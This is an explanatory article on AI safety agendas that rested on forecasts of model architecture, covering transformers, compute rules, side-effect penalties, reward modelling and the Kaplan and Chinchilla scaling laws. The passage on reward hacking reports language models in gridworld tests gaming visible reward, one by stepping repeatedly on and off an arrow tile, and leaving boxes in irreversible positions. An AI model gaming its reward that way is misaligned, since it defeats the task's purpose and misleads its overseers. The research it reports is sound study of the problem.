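# AI safety research agendas built on wrong forecasts of model architecture

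## How a safety plan comes to rest on a forecast of architecture

An AI safety research agenda is a programme of work with a stated route from its results to safer AI. An agenda can take years to produce anything usable, and the models that matter most to it usually do not exist when it begins. Researchers therefore have to work from expectations about how large those models will be, how developers will train them and how they will run. Such an expectation, stated or implied, is an architecture forecast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, calls it infeasible to prepare for AI's risks without a basic model of how people will develop AI. If this is right, every agenda depends on a forecast, and agendas differ in how much of their value they lose when the forecast is wrong.

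### How a transformer produces text

The leading general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units ("neurons") arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths, which make up most of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns. Most of the best models share one design, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation.

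A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 base model), and adds a code for the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts.

An attention layer carries information between positions. For each token, the layer scores how well that token matches itself and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. The vector for "it" can then take on information from the noun that "it" stands for.

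The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers (2,048 in 2017), sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, which is active when the entry is above zero. Later designs have varied the rule for negative entries, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the longer list is still typically four times the vector's width.

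After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The whole run from input to probabilities is one forward pass. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass to get the next one.

Vaswani and colleagues wanted a design without recurrence. Older recurrent networks worked through a text one position after another, so a long text meant a long wait. A transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. In exchange, the number of layers limits how many steps of computation can follow one another within a forward pass, however hard the question. A standard transformer that needs a longer chain of steps has to write tokens and read them back in. (A looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times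 before it produces a token, loosens this limit.)

### Training, and what it costs

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's parameters so that it better predicts the next token in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and developers average this over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty in the right token gives zero.

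Developers then refine the model, in part by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers have also trained models to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text produced before the model acts or answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation during use. Before that, most gains came from larger models, more data and more computation in initial training.

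Two rules of thumb connect a model's size to its cost. Both come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and both count FLOP, single arithmetic operations. In a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Hence:

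- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Compute in use ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

Training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The trained model uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP for a thousand-token answer.

The rules leave out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their models read 1,024 tokens at a time. By their formula, a model with vectors 10,000 numbers wide would use as much computation on this part as on everything else once the text reached 120,000 tokens. The rule for use therefore underestimates the computation needed for very long stretches of reasoning.

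Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. Because the idle parameters add no arithmetic, both rules should count only active parameters, those that the model uses on a given token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) includes in that count the attention parameters, any ordinary feed-forward layers and the chosen experts, and describes six times the count as a widely adopted heuristic. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, also counts only active parameters and adds a correction for the work of routing tokens to experts. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, therefore needs roughly as much arithmetic as the dense model in the example above.

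To run a model, the hardware has to read the parameters from memory as well as do the arithmetic. For a dense model on a single chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per token as the time taken by the slower of the two.

### What an overseer can look at

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a page by the UK AI Security Institute, describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. The page summarises *Loss of Oversight*, a longer report by institute researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) that draws on 25 interviews with experts. The institute lists four things an overseer can examine: a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world, and the messages AI systems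 send one another. Interpretability, the effort to understand a model's inner workings, deals mainly with activations.

People can read a log of actions the same way whatever kind of network produced it. Activations and chains of thought depend much more on how developers built the model, and most architecture forecasts in safety research concern one or the other. The institute judges that current oversight methods largely work on today's systems, but that they depend on "contingent" properties, such as reasoning in text. Its experts disagree about whether architectures that reason in hidden internal states will become dominant.

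### How one tool inherits an assumption

A forecast can get into a plan without anyone writing it down, as a tool OpenAI published in 2023 shows. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in an older model, GPT-2, responds to, and then score that explanation. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2's largest version, which has 48 layers and vectors 1,600 numbers wide (48 × 4 × 1,600 = 307,200). OpenAI wanted to eventually interpret its largest models in order to detect safety problems before and after release.

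Researchers had good reasons to look there. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, feed-forward blocks hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) had also proposed that each neuron in these blocks works like an entry in a memory, becoming active when a certain pattern occurs in the input and then making the tokens that usually follow that pattern more likely. If this was right, researchers could read the model's memory by reading its neurons.

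The tool can help with a future model only if that model has feed-forward neurons, a large part of its computation runs through them, and each is active often enough for an observer to collect examples. A different architecture could break any of these conditions, however good the tool became. The tool also requires each neuron to respond to something a short sentence can describe, which depends heavily on what the model learns in training.

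The tool had trouble with this last requirement. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4's scoring, it covered most of what activated the neuron strongly. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and the technique worked worse on larger models. OpenAI suggested that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a concept that people have no word for. GPT-2 had the kind of neurons that the tool was built to explain, so a wrong forecast of architecture cannot explain the poor scores. The network's design still had some effect, since OpenAI got better scores from models that it trained with different activation functions (in the 2017 design, this function sets negative entries to zero).

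### Four kinds of forecast

The forecasts behind safety agendas concern four features of a model.

- Size: how many parameters future models will have, and how fast that number will grow. OpenAI automated its explanations because people cannot inspect by hand the neurons of a network with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.
- Density: whether a model will use all its parameters on every token. This affects tools that look for meaning in a fixed set of neurons, and any estimate of cost that starts from a total parameter count.
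- Training method: whether a model's abilities will come mainly from predicting text, from reinforcement learning, or from some mixture. The answer shapes which failures researchers prepare for, since a system that learns by pursuing a reward can go wrong in ways that a text predictor may not.
- Where the reasoning happens: in text that a person can read, or in activations. A plan to monitor the chain of thought needs the important steps to appear in the text.

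A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, models could grow as fast as the forecaster expected but leave most of their parameters unused on any one token.

### Stated and unstated forecasts

Shah and colleagues openly assume that the "current paradigm" will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable, and they argue that this will hold for about five years, to 2030. They say that if progress within the paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose relevance, but so would the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, they say, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

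Few agendas are this explicit, but the forecast is very broad. Shah and colleagues define the paradigm by the scaling up of computation and data, by learning and search, and by algorithmic innovations that make these more efficient. A move from dense models to mixture-of-experts models would easily fit that definition, and a move to looped transformers probably would too. The stated assumption could therefore hold even if a narrower assumption that a particular tool depends on failed.

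The same document contains a narrower forecast outside its list of core assumptions. Shah and colleagues observe that current architectures give up some capacity for step-by-step reasoning to train in parallel. They infer that reasoning powerful enough to change a model's goals while it runs may not arise without significant architectural innovation. Partly for this reason, they leave the risk of such goal changes to future work.

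Planners in other fields have met the same difficulty. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), which grew out of work for the US military, advises planners to look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", so that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to events. The dangerous ones are often implicit. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to take continued economic growth for granted. This surprised the head of planning, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered that a downturn was possible. Dewar also warns that an assumption can start out explicit and then become so habitual in an organisation that nobody thinks to question it.

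In AI safety, outsiders often have to supply the forecast that a plan leaves unstated. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety gives a "theory of change" for most of the agendas it lists. For iterative alignment, which improves models by correcting their output, the reviewers list several assumptions, ending with "Maybe assume that thoughts are translucent." They reconstructed these assumptions themselves, spending about two hours on each entry, and researchers who work on iterative alignment might not accept them. Any attempt to recover an unstated forecast runs this risk. It is safer to ask whether the method would still work on a model without the assumed feature. If it would not, the plan depends on that feature, whatever the researchers believed.

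To judge a particular case, one has to know what the forecast was and who made it, which plan depended on it and how much, what developers then built, and which parts of the work remained useful. A wrong forecast does not make the work worthless. OpenAI's procedure of explaining and scoring, for instance, needs only a unit inside a network whose activity researchers can record, and that unit need not be a feed-forward neuron. An agenda can also fail even if its forecast was right, because its method was weak, the problem was harder than anyone thought, or its funding ran out.

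## Plans for agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning

Between about 2016 and 2019, many AI safety researchers expected advanced AI to be an agent that learns by trial and error. Such an agent begins with random parameters and no knowledge of the world. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more reward over time. Programs had learned to play Atari games this way, and reinforcement learning had helped AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players.

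Two researchers have since described the expectation in less guarded terms than the documents of the time. Daniel Filan, one of 17 safety experts interviewed by McLean (2024) for *Big Picture AI Safety*, recalled a time when AlphaGo was the advance that excited everyone and many people expected general AI to resemble it. Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, wrote in October 2024 that he had expected a longer path to general AI, through real-world robotics and deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks).

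### What the agendas assumed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might cause a negative side effect, such as knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way. It might also engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while defeating its purpose, for example by disabling its vision so that it sees no mess. While still learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, so it needs a way to explore safely. The remaining problems were how to supervise an agent when thorough checks are impractical, and how to keep it reliable in surroundings unlike those it trained in.

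Amodei and colleagues listed the growing promise of reinforcement learning first among three trends that made these problems more pressing, ahead of more complex agents and greater autonomy. Their agenda depended partly on that forecast, because some of the problems, they wrote, only make sense for reinforcement learning. But they added that reinforcement learning and supervised learning were "not the only possible paradigms", and that similar issues would probably arise in others.

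*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of tiny test worlds, none larger than 10 by 10 cells, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers actually want. The researchers had very powerful future agents in mind, and reasoned that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple world is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one. They tested two recent agents, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden measure wherever the two differed. The researchers had expected this, because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with the problem.

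A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning the reward from a user's feedback instead of writing it by hand. They described the plan in terms of deep reinforcement learning, a framework they considered general enough for essentially all economically valuable tasks done on a computer. But they named only two assumptions, that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They stated both without reference to any kind of agent, so both could hold for a system that was not trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

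In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote a technical agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, that called for a theory of how an idealised agent should reason. The open questions included how an agent should make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has had no time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The work needed no forecast about training, but the theory would apply to future systems only if they resembled ideal reasoners closely enough. Many of McLean's interviewees criticised MIRI, and they often named a reliance on overly theoretical argument as one of the field's main mistakes, although nobody from MIRI was available to reply.

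### A penalty for side effects

A designer who is worried about one vase can subtract points for breaking it. Nobody can list everything an agent might damage, so Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked out how. At each step the agent receives

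task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how much that matters.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step, and walking through a vase saves two steps. If a broken vase counts as a distance of 0.1 and β is 100, the penalty for breaking it is 10 points, so the agent scores higher by walking around it. An agent that earns 50 points for making an omelette will still break the eggs, even if the penalty is also 10 points. The penalty therefore discourages unnecessary damage while still allowing damage that the task requires.

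The distance has to reflect how much harm the agent has done. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a world from the gridworld suite in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it sideways, and the agent can later push it back. An obvious measure, whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, gives both paths the maximum penalty. Neither path allows an exact return, because even after pushing the box back, the agent stands on the other side of it.

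Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder each possible state of the world is to reach now than it would have been from the baseline. It averages this over all states, counting those that became easier to reach as zero. If the baseline gives access to all 100 states of a small world and the agent's action leaves 60 of them within reach, the distance is 0.4. Pushing a box into a corner rules out many more states than moving it sideways, so the agent takes the longer path.

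The choice of baseline mattered just as much. Krakovna and colleagues built two worlds with a conveyor belt to show why. In one, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal, and the agent should leave the dish alone. In the other, the belt carries a vase towards its end, where it will break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that also counts delay in reaching a state.

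| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because eating it is an irreversible change | The agent saves the vase |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent saves the vase, collects the points, then puts it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent saves the vase |

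The agent puts the vase back because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so it loses points at every step the vase stays intact. The third baseline, which Turner and colleagues had also used, penalizes each action only once. It has to be combined with a prediction of the action's later effects. Otherwise, an agent could put a vase on the belt and receive no penalty when it broke a few steps later.

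On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, while an agent whose penalty used the wrong baseline scored 0. A poorly designed penalty was worse than none. Amodei and colleagues had warned of this in 2016, pointing out that an agent penalised for any departure from the initial state would resist changes made by everyone else.

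All of this depends heavily on the kind of agent. The exact method needs a list of possible states, a simulator to work out what would have happened otherwise, and a do-nothing action. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the method was not tractable beyond gridworlds, and that doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a winding road, because the car would crash. They also chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the hidden performance function, which no designer has outside a toy world.

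### What language models changed

The systems that became general-purpose AI learned from text first. Of the methods in these agendas, learning from human preferences was the easiest to apply to them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. They trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict which clip people would prefer, and trained the agent on the predicted reward. This worked on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the true reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a new behaviour, such as a backflip.

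In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. People compared the model's written answers instead of clips. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3, without changing its architecture, to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Human judges preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the original.

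Reward modelling could be applied to language models because a reward model needs only examples of behaviour that a person can compare, not a list of states or a do-nothing action. Pretraining also removed much of the difficulty, since the model could already write and reinforcement learning only had to steer it. Ouyang and colleagues cited the 2018 reward-modelling agenda for their aim of training a model to act on its user's intentions.

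That agenda also included a competing approach to side effects. Leike and colleagues hoped that a well-learned reward would eliminate them and every other problem caused by a badly specified objective. Krakovna and colleagues were unsure that an agent could learn a general aversion to side effects from human feedback, and expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable. Developers later adopted learned rewards as part of training language models, but not the side-effect penalty.

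Failure to scale does not fully explain why researchers moved on from these penalties. Turner had developed a related method that penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. In 2020 Turner reported that it also worked in a large and chaotic game, where the agent had to destroy red dots without disturbing patterns of green ones. Krakovna was still discussing the research on the podcast AXRP in 2021. In a later reply to Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Krakovna, who had also moved on to other work, agreed that such penalties were "not super useful for alignment", apart from clearing up confusion.

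In reflections from October 2024, Turner blamed the forecast, at least in part. Turner wrote that AI had taken a different path and that the work had "not yet mattered" for general AI. Turner found it hard to imagine that a robot running on a language model would understand a request to clean a room but break vases by taking the request too literally. Such a robot might still break vases by misjudging the effects of its actions.

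Other researchers had judged the penalties a poor route to safe advanced AI before the forecast failed and the turn to language models removed the setting the penalties were designed for. In April 2019 Turner posted a question, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, that quoted Oliver Habryka on a grant for this work. Habryka thought the work very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and reported that various other researchers agreed.

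Safe exploration remained a specialty in reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers benchmarks such as Safety Gym, in which simulated robots steer towards a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. Robots that learn by acting still need safe exploration methods. A language model, however, gets most of its knowledge from existing text, and a wrong guess about the next word of a document harms nobody. Mistakes early in training therefore became less dangerous for general-purpose models, until developers began training them to act.

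### Reward hacking returns

Agents that learn from reward now exist, but they were trained on language before reinforcement learning began. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes reward hacking in reasoning models, which learn from automatically checked rewards, as subtler than in earlier chat models, with more severe consequences when the models act on their own. Researchers have mostly discovered it after the fact, in large proprietary models that outsiders cannot retrain for experiments. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex.

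Çağatan and Zhao returned to the 2017 gridworlds to test language models under controlled conditions. They drew each grid in text symbols and gave it to four models with a list of possible moves but no description of the goal. In a world called Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit, and it earns reward from arrow tiles along the way. GPT-5-mini stepped repeatedly on and off a single arrow tile, even though its reasoning described this back-and-forth movement. Its average hidden score was 12.66. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.42.

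A model that was not told its goal may simply have misunderstood it. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main cause, since the Thinking model did better without any. But the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, so much of what looked like hacking was probably confusion about the task.

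The box world results are weak evidence against Turner's view that language models would not do damage by being too literal. The four models' hidden scores averaged 6.4 to 9.5 points below their visible reward. The original world deducts 10 hidden points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. If Çağatan and Zhao kept those values, every model left the box in an irreversible position in at least 64% of runs. The evidence is weak because a symbol on a grid, unlike a vase in an office, gives a model little sign that anyone cares where the box ends up.

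Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, since a model that already plays fairly well settles on a strategy that earns reward and stops exploring before it finds the safe one. The researchers of 2016 had worried that an ignorant agent would try too many dangerous things, but these models explored too little. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and finer-grained credit for individual actions did not solve the problem.

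The old work helped most with diagnosis. The 2017 suite gave Çağatan and Zhao a hidden score separate from the reward, in worlds small enough to train models in repeatedly. The scores can mislead, however. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the test of whether an agent avoids being switched off, but only because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. An early warning about learned rewards also held up. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reported agents hacking a learned reward, and language models trained on human preferences later exploited flaws in their reward models too.

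The old remedies have contributed less. Amodei and colleagues proposed several, including capping reward and planting loopholes to expose a cheating agent, but called these ideas preliminary. Turner thinks side-effect penalties might still be useful for training language-model agents to check with a person before doing anything drastic, but adds that asking the agents to check may be enough.

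## The forecast of ever larger models and the compute-optimal correction

Once general-purpose AI came to mean language models, forecasters began predicting how large those models would become. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. To guess what would follow, forecasters used a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its training compute. From 2020 to early 2022, the accepted scaling law overstated the benefit of making models larger. Safety researchers used it too, mainly to estimate when very powerful AI would arrive.

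### The advice to grow the model first

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in tokens and in training compute, as long as nothing else was in short supply. For parameters, written N, the law was:

loss ∝ 1 / N^0.076

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many.

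Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can have a larger model or more data, but not both. Kaplan and colleagues worked out which split gave the lowest loss. With C for compute and D for tokens:

- N should grow as C^0.73
- D should grow as C^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should train very large models and stop long before the loss levelled off, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes an apparent contradiction between this advice and the larger exponent for data (0.095) than for parameters. It also notes that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

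"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reported a contradiction in its own results. If data grew as slowly as the paper advised, the loss predicted by its compute law would eventually fall below what its data law allowed for so few tokens. The two laws crossed at about a trillion parameters and 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. The laws had to fail at or before that point, which the paper described as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 appeared within months and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Anyone who used these laws to forecast models much larger than GPT-3 was therefore extending them past the point where the researchers expected them to fail.

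### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind revisited how best to split a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained each size of model four times, for different lengths. At each of 1,500 levels of compute they then picked out the run with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
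- **Fixed budgets.** They set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Small models did badly because of their size, and large ones because the budget ran out after too few tokens. The researchers fitted a parabola to each set of results and took its lowest point. The best size grew as C^0.49.
- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted one equation to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

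The equation was:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because the next word can't be predicted with certainty. The next term is the penalty for limited parameters, and the last is the penalty for limited data. The best split of compute between parameters and tokens depends on how fast these penalties shrink. If the exponents are α for parameters and β for tokens, the best model size grows as C to the power β / (α + β). When the exponents are equal, this power is one half, so parameters and tokens grow at the same rate.

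All three estimates were close to one half, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. In practice, this means about 20 training tokens per parameter. Figures collected by Hoffmann and colleagues show that the large models of the time were far from this ratio.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
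| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The new estimates implied that a model with 40 to 70 billion parameters would have been a better use of the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Human forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023. On BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks.

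Chinchilla's advantage at predicting text is less certain, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had the test passages in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues also had only these two large runs to compare. They saw signs that the best model size grows even more slowly at high compute, in which case even following their rule would produce models that are too large.

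### A thousand times GPT-3

The gap between the two rules widens as the compute budget grows. Suppose a safety researcher in 2020 wanted to predict what a developer would build with 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Under Kaplan's rule, a 1,000-fold increase in compute multiplies parameters by 1,000^0.73, or about 155, and tokens by 1,000^0.27, or about 6.5. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so compute is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and N = √(C/120).

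| | Kaplan's rule, starting from GPT-3 | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.9 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Compute per token in use | 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP |

Both models take the same compute to train, but one is 17 times as large and takes 17 times as much compute to run. Training a 27-trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 280 times as much compute as training either of these.

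### Why the rule of 2020 favoured size

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start (the warm-up) and lower it towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so runs evaluated early had not yet benefited from the lower rate. This made short runs look worse than they could have been. The explanation was reasonable, but two later studies found that the schedule was not the main cause.

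*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) first reproduced Kaplan's result, then fixed one suspected fault at a time. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each step, on one of the paper's two datasets.

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
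| Shorten the warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay in the learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer, which produces the token probabilities, accounts for little of the computation in a large model, but leaving it out missed about 90% of the computation in the smallest models Porian and colleagues trained. The warm-up was also too long for small models. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models needed extra tokens to get through it. Both faults distorted the results for small models, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it did. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann had suspected, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

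In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed most of the error to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into vectors, because the trends looked cleaner without them. These tables can make up half the parameters in a network of 20 million. As such a network grows, the number of other parameters grows faster than the total, so counting only those gives a steeper trend. When Pearce and Song removed the embedding parameters from the Chinchilla formula and restricted it to the sizes that Kaplan had studied, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out.

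The studies differ on how much counting explains, partly because they start from different figures. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 included a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step. Porian and colleagues tried to explain the raw figure, and Pearce and Song the published one. Both groups agree that the Chinchilla exponent is about right, and that Kaplan's came largely from treating small models in a way that did not carry over to large ones.

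In *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, Nardo (2022) pointed out that a mistaken scaling law discourages the experiments that would refute it. The accepted law favoured larger models over more data, so few developers trained on much more than 300 billion tokens, and few saw how much more data would have helped. Nardo estimated that Google spent about $12 million training a 540-billion-parameter model and wasted $9 million of it by dividing compute poorly between model size and training data.

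Still, developers followed Kaplan's rule only in part. Nardo examined 45 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022 and found that parameter counts had roughly tripled each year. With the same compute, the counts would have grown fourfold each year under Kaplan's rule and 2.4-fold under the Chinchilla rule.

### Errors in the correction

The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, noticed that the paper's loss formula did not agree with its other two estimates. At Chinchilla's scale, the formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 training runs from a chart in the paper by reading each dot's position and colour, and fitted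 the formula again.

| | Published by Hoffmann and colleagues | Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 406.4 / N^0.34 | 482.0 / N^0.35 |
| Penalty for limited data | 410.7 / D^0.28 | 2,085.4 / D^0.37 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

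There were two causes. The software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, because the researchers averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. Another clue was the paper's narrow margin of error, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

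The refitted formula, with its exponents unrounded, shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Gopher's penalty is 0.05 for limited parameters and 0.13 for limited data, a total of 0.18. Chinchilla's penalties are about 0.08 each, a total of about 0.16.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the method that fits a parabola to the losses at each fixed compute budget. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted several formulas to models that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then tested them on models with other ratios. Kaplan's formula explained about 50% of the variation in loss in that test, and the Chinchilla formula explained 78%. Neither formula reliably predicts the loss of models that differ much from those used to fit it.

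### Biological anchors

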